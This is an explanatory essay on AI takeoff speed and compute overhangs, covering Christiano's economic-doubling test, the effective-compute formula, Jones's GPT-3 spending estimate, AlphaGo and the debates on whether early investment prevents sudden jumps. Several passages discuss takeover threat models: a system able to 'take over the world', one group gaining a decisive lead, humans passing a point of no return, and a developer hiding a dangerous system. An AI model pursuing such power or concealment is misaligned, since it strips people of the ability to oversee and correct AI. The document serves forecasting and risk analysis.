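# Massive compute investment before human-level AI as a prediction of slow takeoff

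## Takeoff speed and the cost of training AI

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level, or somewhat below it, to far beyond it. Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), here means AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. People have long disagreed about how long takeoff would last. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued over whether machine intelligence would spread over decades, as industrialization did, or arrive within a few hours to a few years. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the present debate to that argument.

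Some people who expect a slow takeoff also expect AI to attract enormous investment in computing power well before it reaches human level. By May 2026, the AI industry's capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mainly chips, data centers and their power supply) was approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI progress. Whether this spending favors a slow takeoff depends on what "slow" means and on how money turns into capability.

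### Slow and fast takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which measured takeoff as the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, finds both endpoints hard to define precisely. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, she prefers to define takeoff by AI's effects on the outside world.

The best-known definition of that kind is a test that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2018. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. In a slow takeoff, weaker AI transforms the economy first, so the world goes through a stage of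 very rapid growth before growth becomes explosive. In a fast takeoff, AI goes from modest economic impact to overwhelming capability within days, months or at most a couple of years. Christiano expects a slow takeoff, roughly because a somewhat worse AI should come first and should already be very useful, though in 2022 he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

The word "slow" is misleading, because a slow takeoff has a larger economic impact at an earlier stage of AI development. In the year before human-level AI appears, the economy under a slow takeoff would already be growing faster than anyone alive has seen, whereas under a fast takeoff that year would look fairly ordinary from outside the laboratories. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Christiano described slow takeoff as meaning more impact, sooner. Yudkowsky objected that the impact comes sooner relative to the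 arrival of superintelligence, but that people who hold the slow view usually expect superintelligence at a later date. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues instead that a smooth takeoff may well be quicker in calendar time.

A slow takeoff would still be fast by everyday standards. Christiano's condition is met if one four-year doubling comes just before a one-year doubling, so the whole takeoff could fit inside a decade. Cotra similarly says that even on the view people call slow, technology would make the world unrecognizable to people alive today only years after AI automates science.

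A fairly small difference in how quickly AI output grows can determine whether a takeoff counts as slow or fast. Suppose people produce a constant 100 units of output a year and AI output simply adds to that. If AI output grows 2.5-fold every year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI is producing 200 units, for a total of 300. Four years earlier the total was about 105, so output has already nearly tripled and the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output instead grows fourfold every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI is producing only 50 units. The total has then risen from about 100 to only 150 over the preceding four years, so the takeoff counts as fast. The real economy is more complicated, since people and machines often need each other's work, but AI output grows smoothly in both cases, which shows that a "fast" takeoff need not be discontinuous.

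### Capability and economic impact

Takeoff speed can mean how fast AI itself improves around human level or how fast its effect on the world grows. Tom Davidson, whose model of takeoff is among the most detailed, separates the two in the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*

A sudden leap in AI capability can still count as a slow takeoff under Christiano's test, which is based on economic growth. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, imagines a government that requisitions a country's major computing centers, scales up existing designs and suddenly gets human-level AI. But the system costs $10,000 for each hour of thought, so it replaces hardly any workers. The economy speeds up only as costs fall, and a four-year doubling of output comes well before any one-year doubling.

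Kokotajlo's essay, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, is the fullest criticism of using economic output to measure takeoff. Faster growth lags behind the AI capabilities that cause it. So does the event most people in the debate care about, which Kokotajlo calls the point of no return, when humans lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. There is no particular reason for the two lags to be the same length. Building factories and displacing established firms takes years, while gaining political influence might take much less time and require only one very capable and very expensive system.

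Kokotajlo draws a historical parallel with European expansion. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans. Yet in the estimates he uses, world output was still on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. He concedes that the analogy is far from perfect. He would rather define a slow takeoff by conditions leading up to the point of no return, such as whether smaller failures give warning, whether many projects share the lead, and whether people are alarmed.

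Yudkowsky expects world output to stay on its trend until very powerful AI abruptly breaks it, because regulation and friction limit how much earlier AI can add. He points out that designing a vaccine already takes about a day and the rest of the delay is bureaucratic, so an AI that designs one in an hour adds almost nothing to output. Similarly, self-driving cars could work for years before governments allow them on the roads.

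These objections seriously weaken the case for using economic output as a measure of danger. They do less to weaken the idea behind the test, that weaker AI will already matter a great deal before human-level AI exists, because a technology can be important without promptly showing up in national accounts. The test has remained in use largely because it is much easier to check than whether people are alarmed. But it measures only economic impact, and conclusions about how fast AI capabilities improve require a further argument.

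### How money becomes capability

AI developers turn money into capability mostly by buying computation. This requires specialized chips, which they own or rent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent the rest from cloud companies.

The chips are used for both training and inference. Training creates a model by processing huge amounts of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model each time someone gives it a question or task. Training compute, the calculations that go into making a model, strongly affects how capable the model is. Inference compute determines how many copies can run at once and how long each can work on a problem. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing capacity for inference and half for research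 and development, which includes training.

Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this went to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data and other research. The share spent on final runs was about 23% at MiniMax and about 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies.

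Those experiments pay for the other ingredient, better algorithms. A better training method reaches the same capability with less computation, so a developer who finds one is in the same position as a developer who has bought more chips. Forecasters combine the two in a single quantity called effective compute:

**E = S × h × a**

S is spending in dollars, h is the amount of computation a dollar buys, and a is algorithmic efficiency, set to 1 in some starting year. If a new method halves the computation needed for a given result, a doubles. S × h is the physical computation, the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform.

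As an example, a developer might spend $100 million on a training run. Nvidia's H100 chip, which analysts use as a common yardstick, can perform up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it costs $2 an hour to rent and achieves 28% of that peak, both within the ranges that Denain and Wu assume, a dollar buys about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. At the growth rates in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the cost of training runs rises 3.5-fold over the following year and chip performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold. The gain from better algorithms is much less certain, and 3-fold is a cautious assumption.

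| | First year | Growth | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| S (spending on the run) | $100 million | × 3.5 | $350 million |
| h (operations per dollar) | 5 × 10¹⁷ | × 1.49 | 7.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| S × h (physical operations) | 5 × 10²⁵ | × 5.2 | 2.6 × 10²⁶ |
| a (algorithmic efficiency) | 1 | × 3 | 3 |
| E (effective compute) | 5 × 10²⁵ | × 15.6 | 7.8 × 10²⁶ |

The middle row can be roughly checked against Epoch AI's separate finding that the computation in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On a logarithmic scale, where the contributions add up, spending supplies a little under half of E's growth. Davidson's slides give a similar split for an earlier decade, when effective compute in the largest runs grew about tenfold a year and spending accounted for half of that growth on the same scale.

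The figure for h is fairly reliable as an average, but growth is uneven. In the data behind Epoch AI's estimate, performance per dollar hardly changed from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as a new generation of chips took over. The figure for a is less certain. In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho puts the reduction in training compute at around tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold, and says that the guess might change from day to day. Across that range, E in the table would grow between 10-fold and 260-fold in the year.

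Others think even the low end of these estimates overstates algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) estimates that core training methods have improved less than tenfold in total since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. That figure also excludes gains from better data and engineering. Some of the disagreement is about what to count. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimates that the cost of *running* a model of a given quality falls about threefold a year, but the cost of training one need not fall at the same rate.

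The formula also treats its factors as independent, which is not quite true. In a second study led by Gundlach, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), 72% of the measured efficiency gain (again on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of computation) came from a single change, the replacement of an older design called the LSTM by the Transformer. The Transformer's advantage grows with scale. According to Ho's Epoch AI essay, it was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. So some of the apparently steady progress in algorithms comes from an old invention becoming more useful as budgets rise. The experiments were tiny, and Ho points out that applying their results to the largest models means extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. But if the pattern holds, S partly drives a. S also affects a because researchers need computation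 to test their ideas.

### What early spending might reveal

Of the three factors, spending is the one a few people can change by decision. A board or a government can multiply a budget in an afternoon if the money and the chips exist, while better chips depend on new hardware generations and better algorithms depend on research.

If a discovery convinced the backers of the developer in the table to raise the budget for its next run from $100 million to $10 billion, E would rise a hundredfold as soon as the chips were running. Ordinary progress, at 15.6-fold a year, would take about 20 months to produce the same increase. If the developer were already spending $10 billion and could at most triple it, the increase would equal only about five months of ordinary progress. Capacity that sits unused until someone has a reason to use it is called an overhang, and heavy early spending seems to use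 it up.

The question is what large spending before human-level AI implies about the speed of later progress. In the formula, early spending limits how far S can still jump but gives no direct evidence about a, which might climb very quickly once AI systems do the research themselves. The answer matters because it bears on whether one small group could leap ahead of everyone else. Cotra writes that if a six-month lead in AI became a lead of centuries in weapons technology, the country that held it could probably impose its will on the rest.

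## What a compute overhang is

A compute overhang is the factor by which a project could raise its effective compute within about a year of finding a system worth scaling. With S as spending, h as computation per dollar and a as algorithmic efficiency:

**Overhang = (S₁ / S₀) × (h₁ / h₀) × (a₁ / a₀)**

The subscript 0 marks a value at the moment of discovery, and 1 marks the value the project could reach a year later. The year is a rough cutoff that leaves time to raise money, rent computers and install chips that suppliers can deliver soon, but not to build a chip factory.

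Suppose a project spending $100 million a year on computing finds a promising system, and investors would give it ten times as much. Its bidding for chips raises rents by a quarter, so each dollar buys 20% less computation, and its engineers double the system's efficiency. The overhang is then 10 × 0.8 × 2, or 16. An overhang produces a sudden jump only if it is much larger than the growth that would have happened anyway. This one is not, because effective compute in the earlier worked example grew 15.6-fold in one ordinary year.

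### Four kinds of overhang

People use the word "overhang" for at least four different reserves, which act on different terms of the formula.

| Kind | What exists already | Term it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware overhang | Chips that serve other uses | h |
| Spending overhang | Money that developers could spend but haven't | S |
| Algorithmic overhang | Chips that better algorithms would use more efficiently | a |
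| Deployed-fleet overhang | Chips already running AI | The part of S × h that goes to the new system |

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which people can divert large quantities of computing hardware to powerful AI as soon as someone develops the software. Graphics chips are an example. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, manufacturers were making close to 100 million of them a year, mostly for video games, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). The arithmetic behind game graphics also suits language models, and the factories could switch quickly to new designs. A large pool of convertible chips keeps h high while a project multiplies its budget. Without one, the project has to compete for scarce chips, and h falls as S rises.

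The developer in the earlier example, whose backers could raise its budget from $100 million to $10 billion, has a spending overhang of 100 if the extra money can buy chips at the same price.

An algorithmic overhang needs no new chips, so chip production doesn't limit it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes AI systems that become much more capable on existing hardware by finding better network architectures, training methods, data and supporting software. An algorithmic overhang is also the hardest kind to measure in advance, because nobody knows how efficient an undiscovered algorithm will be, whereas a company's accounts show roughly how much more it could spend.

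Chips already running AI are a different kind of reserve, because their owner has paid for them. When a better model appears, the owner can switch the same machines to it without buying more chips or waiting for delivery. Any improvement in a model also applies to the whole fleet at once, though how many copies of a human-level system the fleet could run is a separate calculation. So a company that spends its spare money on chips closes its spending overhang and enlarges its deployed fleet.

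### When software comes last

The idea came out of an argument about whether hardware or software would hold AI back. The roboticist Hans Moravec and others had predicted that computers would cheaply match the processing power of the human brain within a few decades, and that human-level AI would soon follow. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, and the philosopher Anders Sandberg examined that prediction in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), which they presented at a conference in Munich. Sandberg summarized the talk the next day in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010).

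Critics of the prediction said that people could have fast hardware without knowing how to write the software. Shulman and Sandberg found some support for this. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, without an equally radical improvement in AI. AI may need a series of rare insights, each building on the last, in which case 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten.

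They asked what follows if the critics are right. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will appear about when the most expensive computers can just manage to run it. Its makers will have little computing power to spare, and further growth will have to wait for more hardware. But if software is the bottleneck, hardware will be good enough for human-level AI years before anyone knows how to build it, and will keep getting cheaper in the meantime. Whoever finds the last missing insight can then immediately run the system faster, make it bigger or run many copies.

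A simple calculation shows how much the delay matters. Suppose the hardware to run one human-level AI costs $1 billion today, and the price of computation halves every 18 months, a common version of Moore's law.

| Software arrives | Hardware cost of one system | Systems that $1 billion can run |
|---|---|---|
| Now | $1 billion | 1 |
| In 15 years | About $1 million | About 1,000 |
| In 30 years | About $1,000 | About 1 million |

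People who are optimistic about software should expect an early takeoff that begins at the pace of hardware growth, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a late, smooth takeoff.

In a conference abstract, Anna Salamon (2011) noted that if software is the constraint, there may already be enough hardware to run AI at far more than human speed by the time anyone designs it. She and Luke Muehlhauser, both then at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, made the case at greater length in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) defined a "computing overhang" as the cheap computing power left unused if hardware keeps improving while the algorithms prove "fiendishly difficult".

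Bostrom discussed hardware overhang more fully in *Superintelligence*. He thought adding hardware would probably be one of the easier ways to improve a human-level system. A project whose system ran on a personal computer could scale it up by a factor of thousands for a million dollars, and custom chips might add another factor of ten to a hundred. But he thought the first system might instead come from a large project that already used expensive supercomputers and so could not scale up cheaply. This is one reason he did not rule out a slow takeoff.

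The software-last argument assumes that researchers leave cheap hardware unused until the right software arrives, and this assumption is its weak point. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, one participant found it surprising, arguing that if hardware is cheap, useful and a partial substitute for good software, people should already be using a lot of it on the way to human-level AI. Another participant suggested that the right algorithm might be so different from earlier ones that it doesn't work at all until it suddenly does, but added that the sudden jump would then need an explanation other than the overhang.

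Whether an overhang forms therefore depends heavily on how well hardware can substitute for software. If substitution is easy, extra computing power makes AI possible earlier, while running it is still expensive, and the 15-year delay in the table doesn't occur. Language models have mostly followed this pattern, since developers got much of the improvement by training similar designs on more computation. If substitution is impossible, the original argument holds. Spending on weaker AI in the meantime doesn't remove the jump, because the chips it paid for will be available when the missing algorithm is found.

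The argument has also influenced company strategy. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who thinks building human-level AI sooner would probably mean a slower takeoff because there would be "less of a compute overhang". This turns Shulman and Sandberg's reasoning into a case for moving quickly. The post adds that an overhang could also come from a sudden increase in the money available for computing, or from a ban on large training runs, since chips would keep accumulating while nobody could use them for those runs.

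### Jones's calculation for GPT-3

In a 2020 blog post, *Are we in an AI overhang?*, the researcher Andy Jones applied the idea to money. OpenAI had just released GPT-3, a language model much larger than its predecessor, and Jones asked how much larger the next one could be if big technology companies took the approach seriously. He defined an overhang differently from earlier writers, as a period in which people could already build transformative AI but haven't, because no one has realized it is possible.

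Jones put the cost of GPT-3's training computation at $5 million, with perhaps another $10 million for labor. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital expenditure, which Jones rounded to $100 billion for the three together. Spending $1 billion on a single model looked entirely plausible against those budgets, since it was 2.5% of one company's annual spending in those two categories and less than Waymo, Google's self-driving car affiliate, was raising in one funding round.

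A billion dollars is 200 times GPT-3's computing cost, or about 67 times the total with labor. Jones called it a factor of 100.

Jones then looked for savings in the price of computation. His $5 million estimate assumed Nvidia's V100, a data center chip, at $10,000 each and a speed of 30 trillion operations a second. Spread over a year's use, that comes to about $1,000 for each petaflop-day, the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for one day. A gaming card, the RTX 2080 Ti, cost $1,000 and could in principle perform 125 trillion operations a second, which lowers the price to about $25, a fortieth as much. Jones suspected that practical obstacles would keep anyone from reaching that price, so he put the saving at tenfold or more.

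In the formula, the larger budget multiplies S by about 100, and the cheaper computation multiplies h by 10 or more. Jones concluded that existing technology budgets could support models 100 to 1,000 times the size of GPT-3 in the very near term. He speculated about another factor of 1,000 after that, up to $1 trillion for a model, but thought existing markets couldn't finance it. Governments might be able to, because the Apollo program took a share of the American economy that would be worth about $1 trillion today.

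Several obstacles might have prevented the first thousandfold increase. A model 1,000 times larger would need about 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), though Jones thought that books alone could supply that much. Connecting 500,000 chips is much harder than connecting 500. The published trends behind the optimism were also expected to break down at around 10,000 petaflop-days, well short of what the companies could afford.

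The supply of chips was the most serious limit. Jones estimated that GPT-3's chips amounted to about 1% of Nvidia's data center sales in one quarter, so a year's sales would cover about 400 times GPT-3. One company that bought everything could reach the middle of his range, while three companies sharing the supply equally would get about 130 times each. To approach 1,000 times within a year, somebody would have had to divert chips from other uses, such as gaming cards or the machines already in cloud data centers. The upper end of Jones's spending overhang therefore depended on a hardware overhang as well.

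Jones expected the race to larger models to start within months. In the comments, a reader asked why Google, which had invented the Transformer, hadn't already trained a much larger model. Another replied that the managers of Google's AI laboratories didn't believe scaling would work. Epoch AI has found that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes almost three years and a thousandfold increase more than four. Jones was right that the money was available in 2020, but companies spent it over several years as they became convinced, so "finding a system worth scaling" partly means persuading the people who control the budget.

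Jones also measured something different from Shulman and Sandberg. They considered the hardware for running a human-level system that already works, while Jones considered the money for training a larger system, which might not be human-level. A project can have plenty of that hardware and little money for training, or the reverse.

### Hard cases for the definition

A compute overhang should include busy chips if the project could get them within the year at a price it can pay. Almost no chip sits completely idle, so counting only idle chips would leave hardly any overhang. Chips in a cloud data center usually qualify, because they can change customers quickly. Second Thoughts reports that in 2026 the AI company xAI handed an entire data center, Colossus 1, to its competitor Anthropic. Graphics cards in home computers mostly don't qualify. Their circuits are suitable, but a large training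 run needs thousands of chips with very fast connections between them.

The price of chips depends on who else wants them. Bostrom pointed out that in a competitive market, investors would bid up the price of existing computers until running one more copy of an AI cost about as much as it earned. If only one project knew how to use the chips, it could get them for much less. Second Thoughts finds that rents for four-year-old H100 chips had been falling but began to rise steeply in 2026, because demand for AI had absorbed all the available chips, old and new. Diverting a chip from its current use costs far more in such a market than it did when most graphics chips were used for video games.

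Money that can't buy chips for two years doesn't count toward a compute overhang, except for whatever compute it can rent in the meantime. Ordinary growth continues during the wait, so the delayed purchase produces somewhat faster growth rather than a jump. If spending on training runs rises 3.5-fold a year, it will rise about 12-fold in two years without any special effort. A hundredfold increase that takes two years to arrive therefore leaves the project only about eight times above the trend, instead of the 100 times it would have been if the chips had been available at once.

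The world's total stock of chips sets an upper limit on what any one project could do, but it is a poor guide to what a project could achieve in practice, because no single actor controls it. A project with 5% of the world's AI computing capacity could multiply its physical computation by at most 20, even if it took over every other AI chip. Second Thoughts estimates that installed capacity doubles every seven months, or grows about 3.3-fold a year, so a project that also bought every new chip for a year could reach a factor of about 66. Any actual project would get much less. Several projects also can't each count the same spare chips, since only one of them can have a given chip at a time.

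Total compute matters more if a discovery spreads. If a developer sells access to a new system, publishes it or has it stolen, every owner of suitable chips can start running it. AI's effect on the world may then grow very quickly without any one group getting far ahead. A single actor would need control of other people's machines to get the same jump. In Kokotajlo's scenario, a government gains that control by requisitioning the country's computing centers.

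## The argument that valuable AI attracts investment early

The large spending overhang that Jones found in 2020 existed because the people who controlled the budgets didn't yet believe in scaling. Christiano expects them to believe in it well before human-level AI exists. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he argues from two generalizations. The first is that many people usually work on a field that is worth a lot of money, and the second is that when many people work on a field and make steady progress, most of that progress doesn't come in giant jumps. He presents both as what typically happens, and therefore as a good guess about AI.

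Applied to spending, the argument goes like this:

1. AI below human level is valuable.
2. Its value rises with the computing power behind it.
3. Investors notice this and can profit from it.
4. Their money becomes working chips before human-level AI arrives.
5. By then, developers are already spending most of what they could quickly raise, so a sudden burst of spending would add little.

It follows that no small team can leap ahead of everyone else by scaling up something that others neglected.

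Shulman explains the link between value and computing power in *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023* (2023). Anyone with a piece of software can copy it freely, but every chip costs money, so a developer's spending on chips limits how many models it can run and how large a model it can train. Shulman thought that, among the drivers of recent progress, spending on training hardware was the one that had really departed from its earlier trend.

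Christiano expects much of the money to come before AI turns a profit, in the hope of future earnings, and expects this speculative investment to grow with the stakes. He also thinks that large coalitions systematically beat small ones, because a company can raise huge sums and hire many people to work on similar projects. The atomic bomb is about the most sudden technology he can think of, but he points out in Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky that it took years and tens of billions of dollars, and that the United States, which built it, accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending.

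The conclusion covers only jumps that come from more spending, not jumps in algorithmic efficiency. Christiano partly addresses this with a rough estimate that a year of software progress is worth about a doubling of hardware. At that rate, a team with 1% of the leader's chips would need a software lead of six or seven years to catch up. If algorithms instead improve tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, a two-year lead would be enough. The argument also assumes that human-level AI will come from the kind of AI that is already attracting investment, which Yudkowsky disputes.

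### Raising half as much six months earlier

Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which Yudkowsky answers passage by passage in Yudkowsky and Christiano, gives a one-step version of the argument. If someone can raise $X to train a system that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise $X/2 to train a system that could merely transform the world, because they would have earned six months of "absurd profits" before the stronger system arrived.

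If X is $10 billion, the earlier developer needs $5 billion. To get that back in six months, it has to earn $10 billion a year above its running costs. That is less than 0.01% of world output, which is over $100 trillion a year, and a tiny amount for a system that is transforming the world. If the $5 billion project is worthwhile, the same reasoning applies to a $2.5 billion project six months before that. Halving the original $10 billion ten times, which takes us back five years, gives a budget of about $10 million.

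Spending that doubles every six months grows fourfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training runs has actually grown 3.5-fold a year. The close match is partly luck, because the argument gives no reason to choose six months as the interval, but it shows that the step describes a plausible rate of growth.

Because each project has about twice the budget of the one before it, there is a limit to how far any one team can jump ahead. A team that raises $10 billion has twice the previous project's budget, which is a modest advantage. It could have a hundred times the previous budget only if investors had passed up six or seven profitable opportunities in a row. Christiano makes the same argument about military force. If a system would give its owner a decisive military advantage, someone else could have spent less earlier, gained a fairly large advantage and used it to take the later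 project's resources.

This argument assumes that returns are smooth, so that a system costing half as much is worth roughly half as much. The table compares two invented cases, one in which earnings are proportional to the training budget and one in which they jump when the budget reaches $10 billion.

| Training budget | Six months' earnings if returns are smooth | Six months' earnings if returns jump |
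|---|---|---|
| $2.5 billion | $25 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $5 billion | $50 billion | $1 billion |
| $10 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion |

If returns are smooth, every system earns back ten times its cost, and investors build them all. If returns jump instead, investors would lose $2 billion on the cheapest system and $4 billion on the next, so sensible investors build neither, and the first team to raise $10 billion has no close competitor. The argument that valuable AI attracts investment early can therefore fail even if investors are well informed and act at once.

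Yudkowsky objects to this assumption. He agrees that a more primitive version of a world-changing technology should make plenty of money if there are no uneven parts in "the tech curve, the cognition curve, or the environment curve". But he argues that a small improvement in design might greatly improve how well a system thinks, and that slightly better thinking might make new things possible. He asks where to find the earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and 10% of Amazon's market value. Amazon's own history weakens this example, because the company once had most of those ideas and a small fraction of its present value, and investors funded its growth over many years.

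The best evidence for smooth returns comes from scaling laws, which relate the computation that goes into a language model to its accuracy at predicting text. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, the two disagree about how far to trust these laws. The laws had held while computation grew by a factor of 100 million to a billion, which made Shulman confident that they would hold for another factor of a hundred or so, but not for another factor of ten billion. Yudkowsky thought models might keep scoring as the laws predicted but no longer seem much smarter. Even a smooth scaling law doesn't guarantee smooth earnings, since a customer may pay nothing for a program that makes one serious mistake a day but a great deal for one that makes one a year.

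The argument also assumes that the profits reach the developer. Yudkowsky notes that when several companies compete, they may earn much less than their products are worth to customers. An earlier system could therefore transform the world without repaying its investors, though companies would still build it if they expected to be among the winners. The developer must also be willing to sell the system. A developer who couldn't control a dangerous system, or didn't want to attract attention, might give up the six months of profits.

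### Why Go software jumped

AlphaGo, a program made by Google's DeepMind to play the board game Go, seems to be a counterexample. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Two years earlier, in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had suggested that at the existing rate of progress a program might beat the world champion in about a decade. Yudkowsky often cites AlphaGo as a case of AI progress breaking its trend.

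Christiano's explanation is that hardly anyone had been paying for better Go software. Before DeepMind, the best programs came from individuals and small groups. A single programmer did most of the work on Zen, one of the leading programs. When a large laboratory took up the problem, spending rose enormously and the programs improved quickly.

In work with colleagues, Christiano tries to measure how far AlphaGo jumped ahead of earlier Go programs. Go players express differences in strength in "stones", after the extra pieces a weaker player may place on the board before the game begins. Programs improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. By DeepMind's figures, the first AlphaGo, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of 2012. Christiano attributes about one of those stones to more computing power during play, so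 the first version wasn't far from the old trend.

AlphaGo's successors departed further from the earlier trend. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other, earlier programs had gained about 200 points a year. DeepMind's later system, which learned without human games, was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That gain would have taken 16 years at the old rate but took about five, putting the system 11 years ahead of the trend. Some of this lead came from better hardware, and a system that plays against itself tends to get an inflated rating. Christiano first estimated the true lead at five years, then revised his estimate to about ten.

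Some evidence from before the match supports his explanation. Shulman bet on AlphaGo to beat Lee Sedol, and says that DeepMind's enormous increase in spending on Go was a big part of his reason, along with the strength of the version that had beaten Fan Hui. But the explanation doesn't account for the size of the jump. Nobody can tell how much of the ten-year lead came from DeepMind's money and how much from its ideas without knowing how Go strength normally depends on research spending, a relationship Christiano says is the key input to any prediction.

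If money was the main cause of the jump, AI in general can't repeat it once AI is a large industry. A laboratory can spend thousands of times more than a lone programmer, but not thousands of times more than ten other laboratories. Christiano predicts that people can improve a technology more easily when little money has gone into it. He separately predicts that people will be spending a great deal on all the relevant technologies by the time human-level AI is close. He imagines investment so large that the supply of skilled workers would be the main limit.

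Yudkowsky replies that the argument depends on how one draws the boundaries of a field. Companies were investing billions in better software before 2016, but DeepMind still pulled ahead in Go because no comparable team was building the same kind of system. Christiano answers that investment in software in general was not investment in Go. This is fair, but it means that total AI spending alone can't show whether a jump is possible. One also has to know how much of the money goes to the designs that will matter.

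In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano also says his view would become more like Yudkowsky's if the world went from having spent $100 billion on AI research in total to spending $1 trillion in a single year. AI as a whole would then repeat what happened in Go, on a much larger scale. In the earlier worked example, spending grew 3.5-fold in a year and effective compute grew 15.6-fold. If spending grew tenfold instead, at the same chip prices, effective compute would grow about 45-fold. The AI industry's capital expenditure has now come close to $1 trillion a year, so how steadily it grew matters as much as its size.

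### Whether investors act in time

The argument depends on investors seeing the opportunity early and acting on it. In September 2021, Yudkowsky questioned this, citing that week's fall in markets over the troubles of Evergrande, an indebted Chinese property developer. He had already been reading about those troubles for several weeks, and he thought markets had been similarly late to react to Covid and the mortgage crisis. Anyone can sell a stock in seconds, but very few people can start an AI laboratory or a chip factory. He asked why investment in AI should be early and smooth if even the stock market reacts late and in sudden swings.

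Christiano noted that the market had fallen only 1.5% between Friday's close and Tuesday's opening, after drifting down 2.5% over the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky agreed that a movement of about 2% was little more than noise, and said he had meant the wider swings. A delay of a few weeks in investors' reactions barely weakens an argument about years of investment, but a longer delay weakens it more. If alert investors would increase spending fourfold a year, a one-year delay leaves a fourfold spending overhang and a two-year delay leaves a 16-fold one. At that rate, the factor of 100 that Jones found for GPT-3 corresponds to a delay of a little over three years.

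In Shulman and Yudkowsky, Shulman says that developers were slow to scale up neural networks during the 2010s, when they could have kept making models larger until they ran out of money. He counts this delay among the ordinary mistakes of history. But the argument allows for investors missing a decade of opportunities, as long as they catch up before human-level AI arrives.

Whether massive investment comes before human-level AI depends on how soon human-level AI arrives, because companies need time to build data centers and even more time to build chip factories. When Yudkowsky asked whether the forecast would change if the critical events happened in 2025 rather than 2055, Christiano answered that a radical transformation by 2025 would violate some of its important assumptions, and that he wouldn't rely on it much in that case. Someone who expects human-level AI very soon therefore has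 less reason to rely on the early investment argument, unless the chips are already in place.

Yudkowsky also argued that a slightly weaker system may exist before the decisive one without producing a result exciting enough to make a company's board commit $100 million to scaling it up. In that case, the weaker system wouldn't bring the investment forward. GPT-3 fits this description fairly well, since it impressed many researchers in 2020 but didn't immediately set off the race that Jones expected.

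### Whether regulation stops weak AI from earning money

In 2021 the most disputed premise was that AI below human level would earn much money. Yudkowsky argued that the economy rejects improvements that need only a little cleverness. In his view, regulation accounts for most of the cost of airplanes and medical technology, and the law prevents people from building houses, so better engineering would change little. He compared e-gold, an early digital currency that the authorities shut down, with Bitcoin, which escaped them long enough to become enormous. He thought AI would attract rapidly growing investment mainly if it could make huge profits in a way that officials couldn't effectively prohibit.

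Christiano and Cotra thought Yudkowsky was looking at the wrong industries. They agreed that housing and healthcare would change slowly, but expected rapid growth to begin in places such as chip factories, data centers, mining and solar power. Cotra added that much of this work is lightly regulated and not visible to customers. For instance, Google was already using machine learning to distribute work among its own AI chips. Christiano also thought it unlikely that every country would block such industries. Yudkowsky answered that regulators across the developed world make the same mistakes almost without exception.

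Shulman went through the official breakdown of the American economy and listed sectors where he thought AI could spread without much legal obstruction.

| Sector | Rough annual size | Why regulation would not stop AI |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | Trillions of dollars | The law permits robotic factories, and companies can build in friendly places |
| Finance | Over $1 trillion | AI can work in sales and management |
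| Restaurants, grocery stores and hotels | About $1 trillion | Most places allow machines to take orders and track stock |
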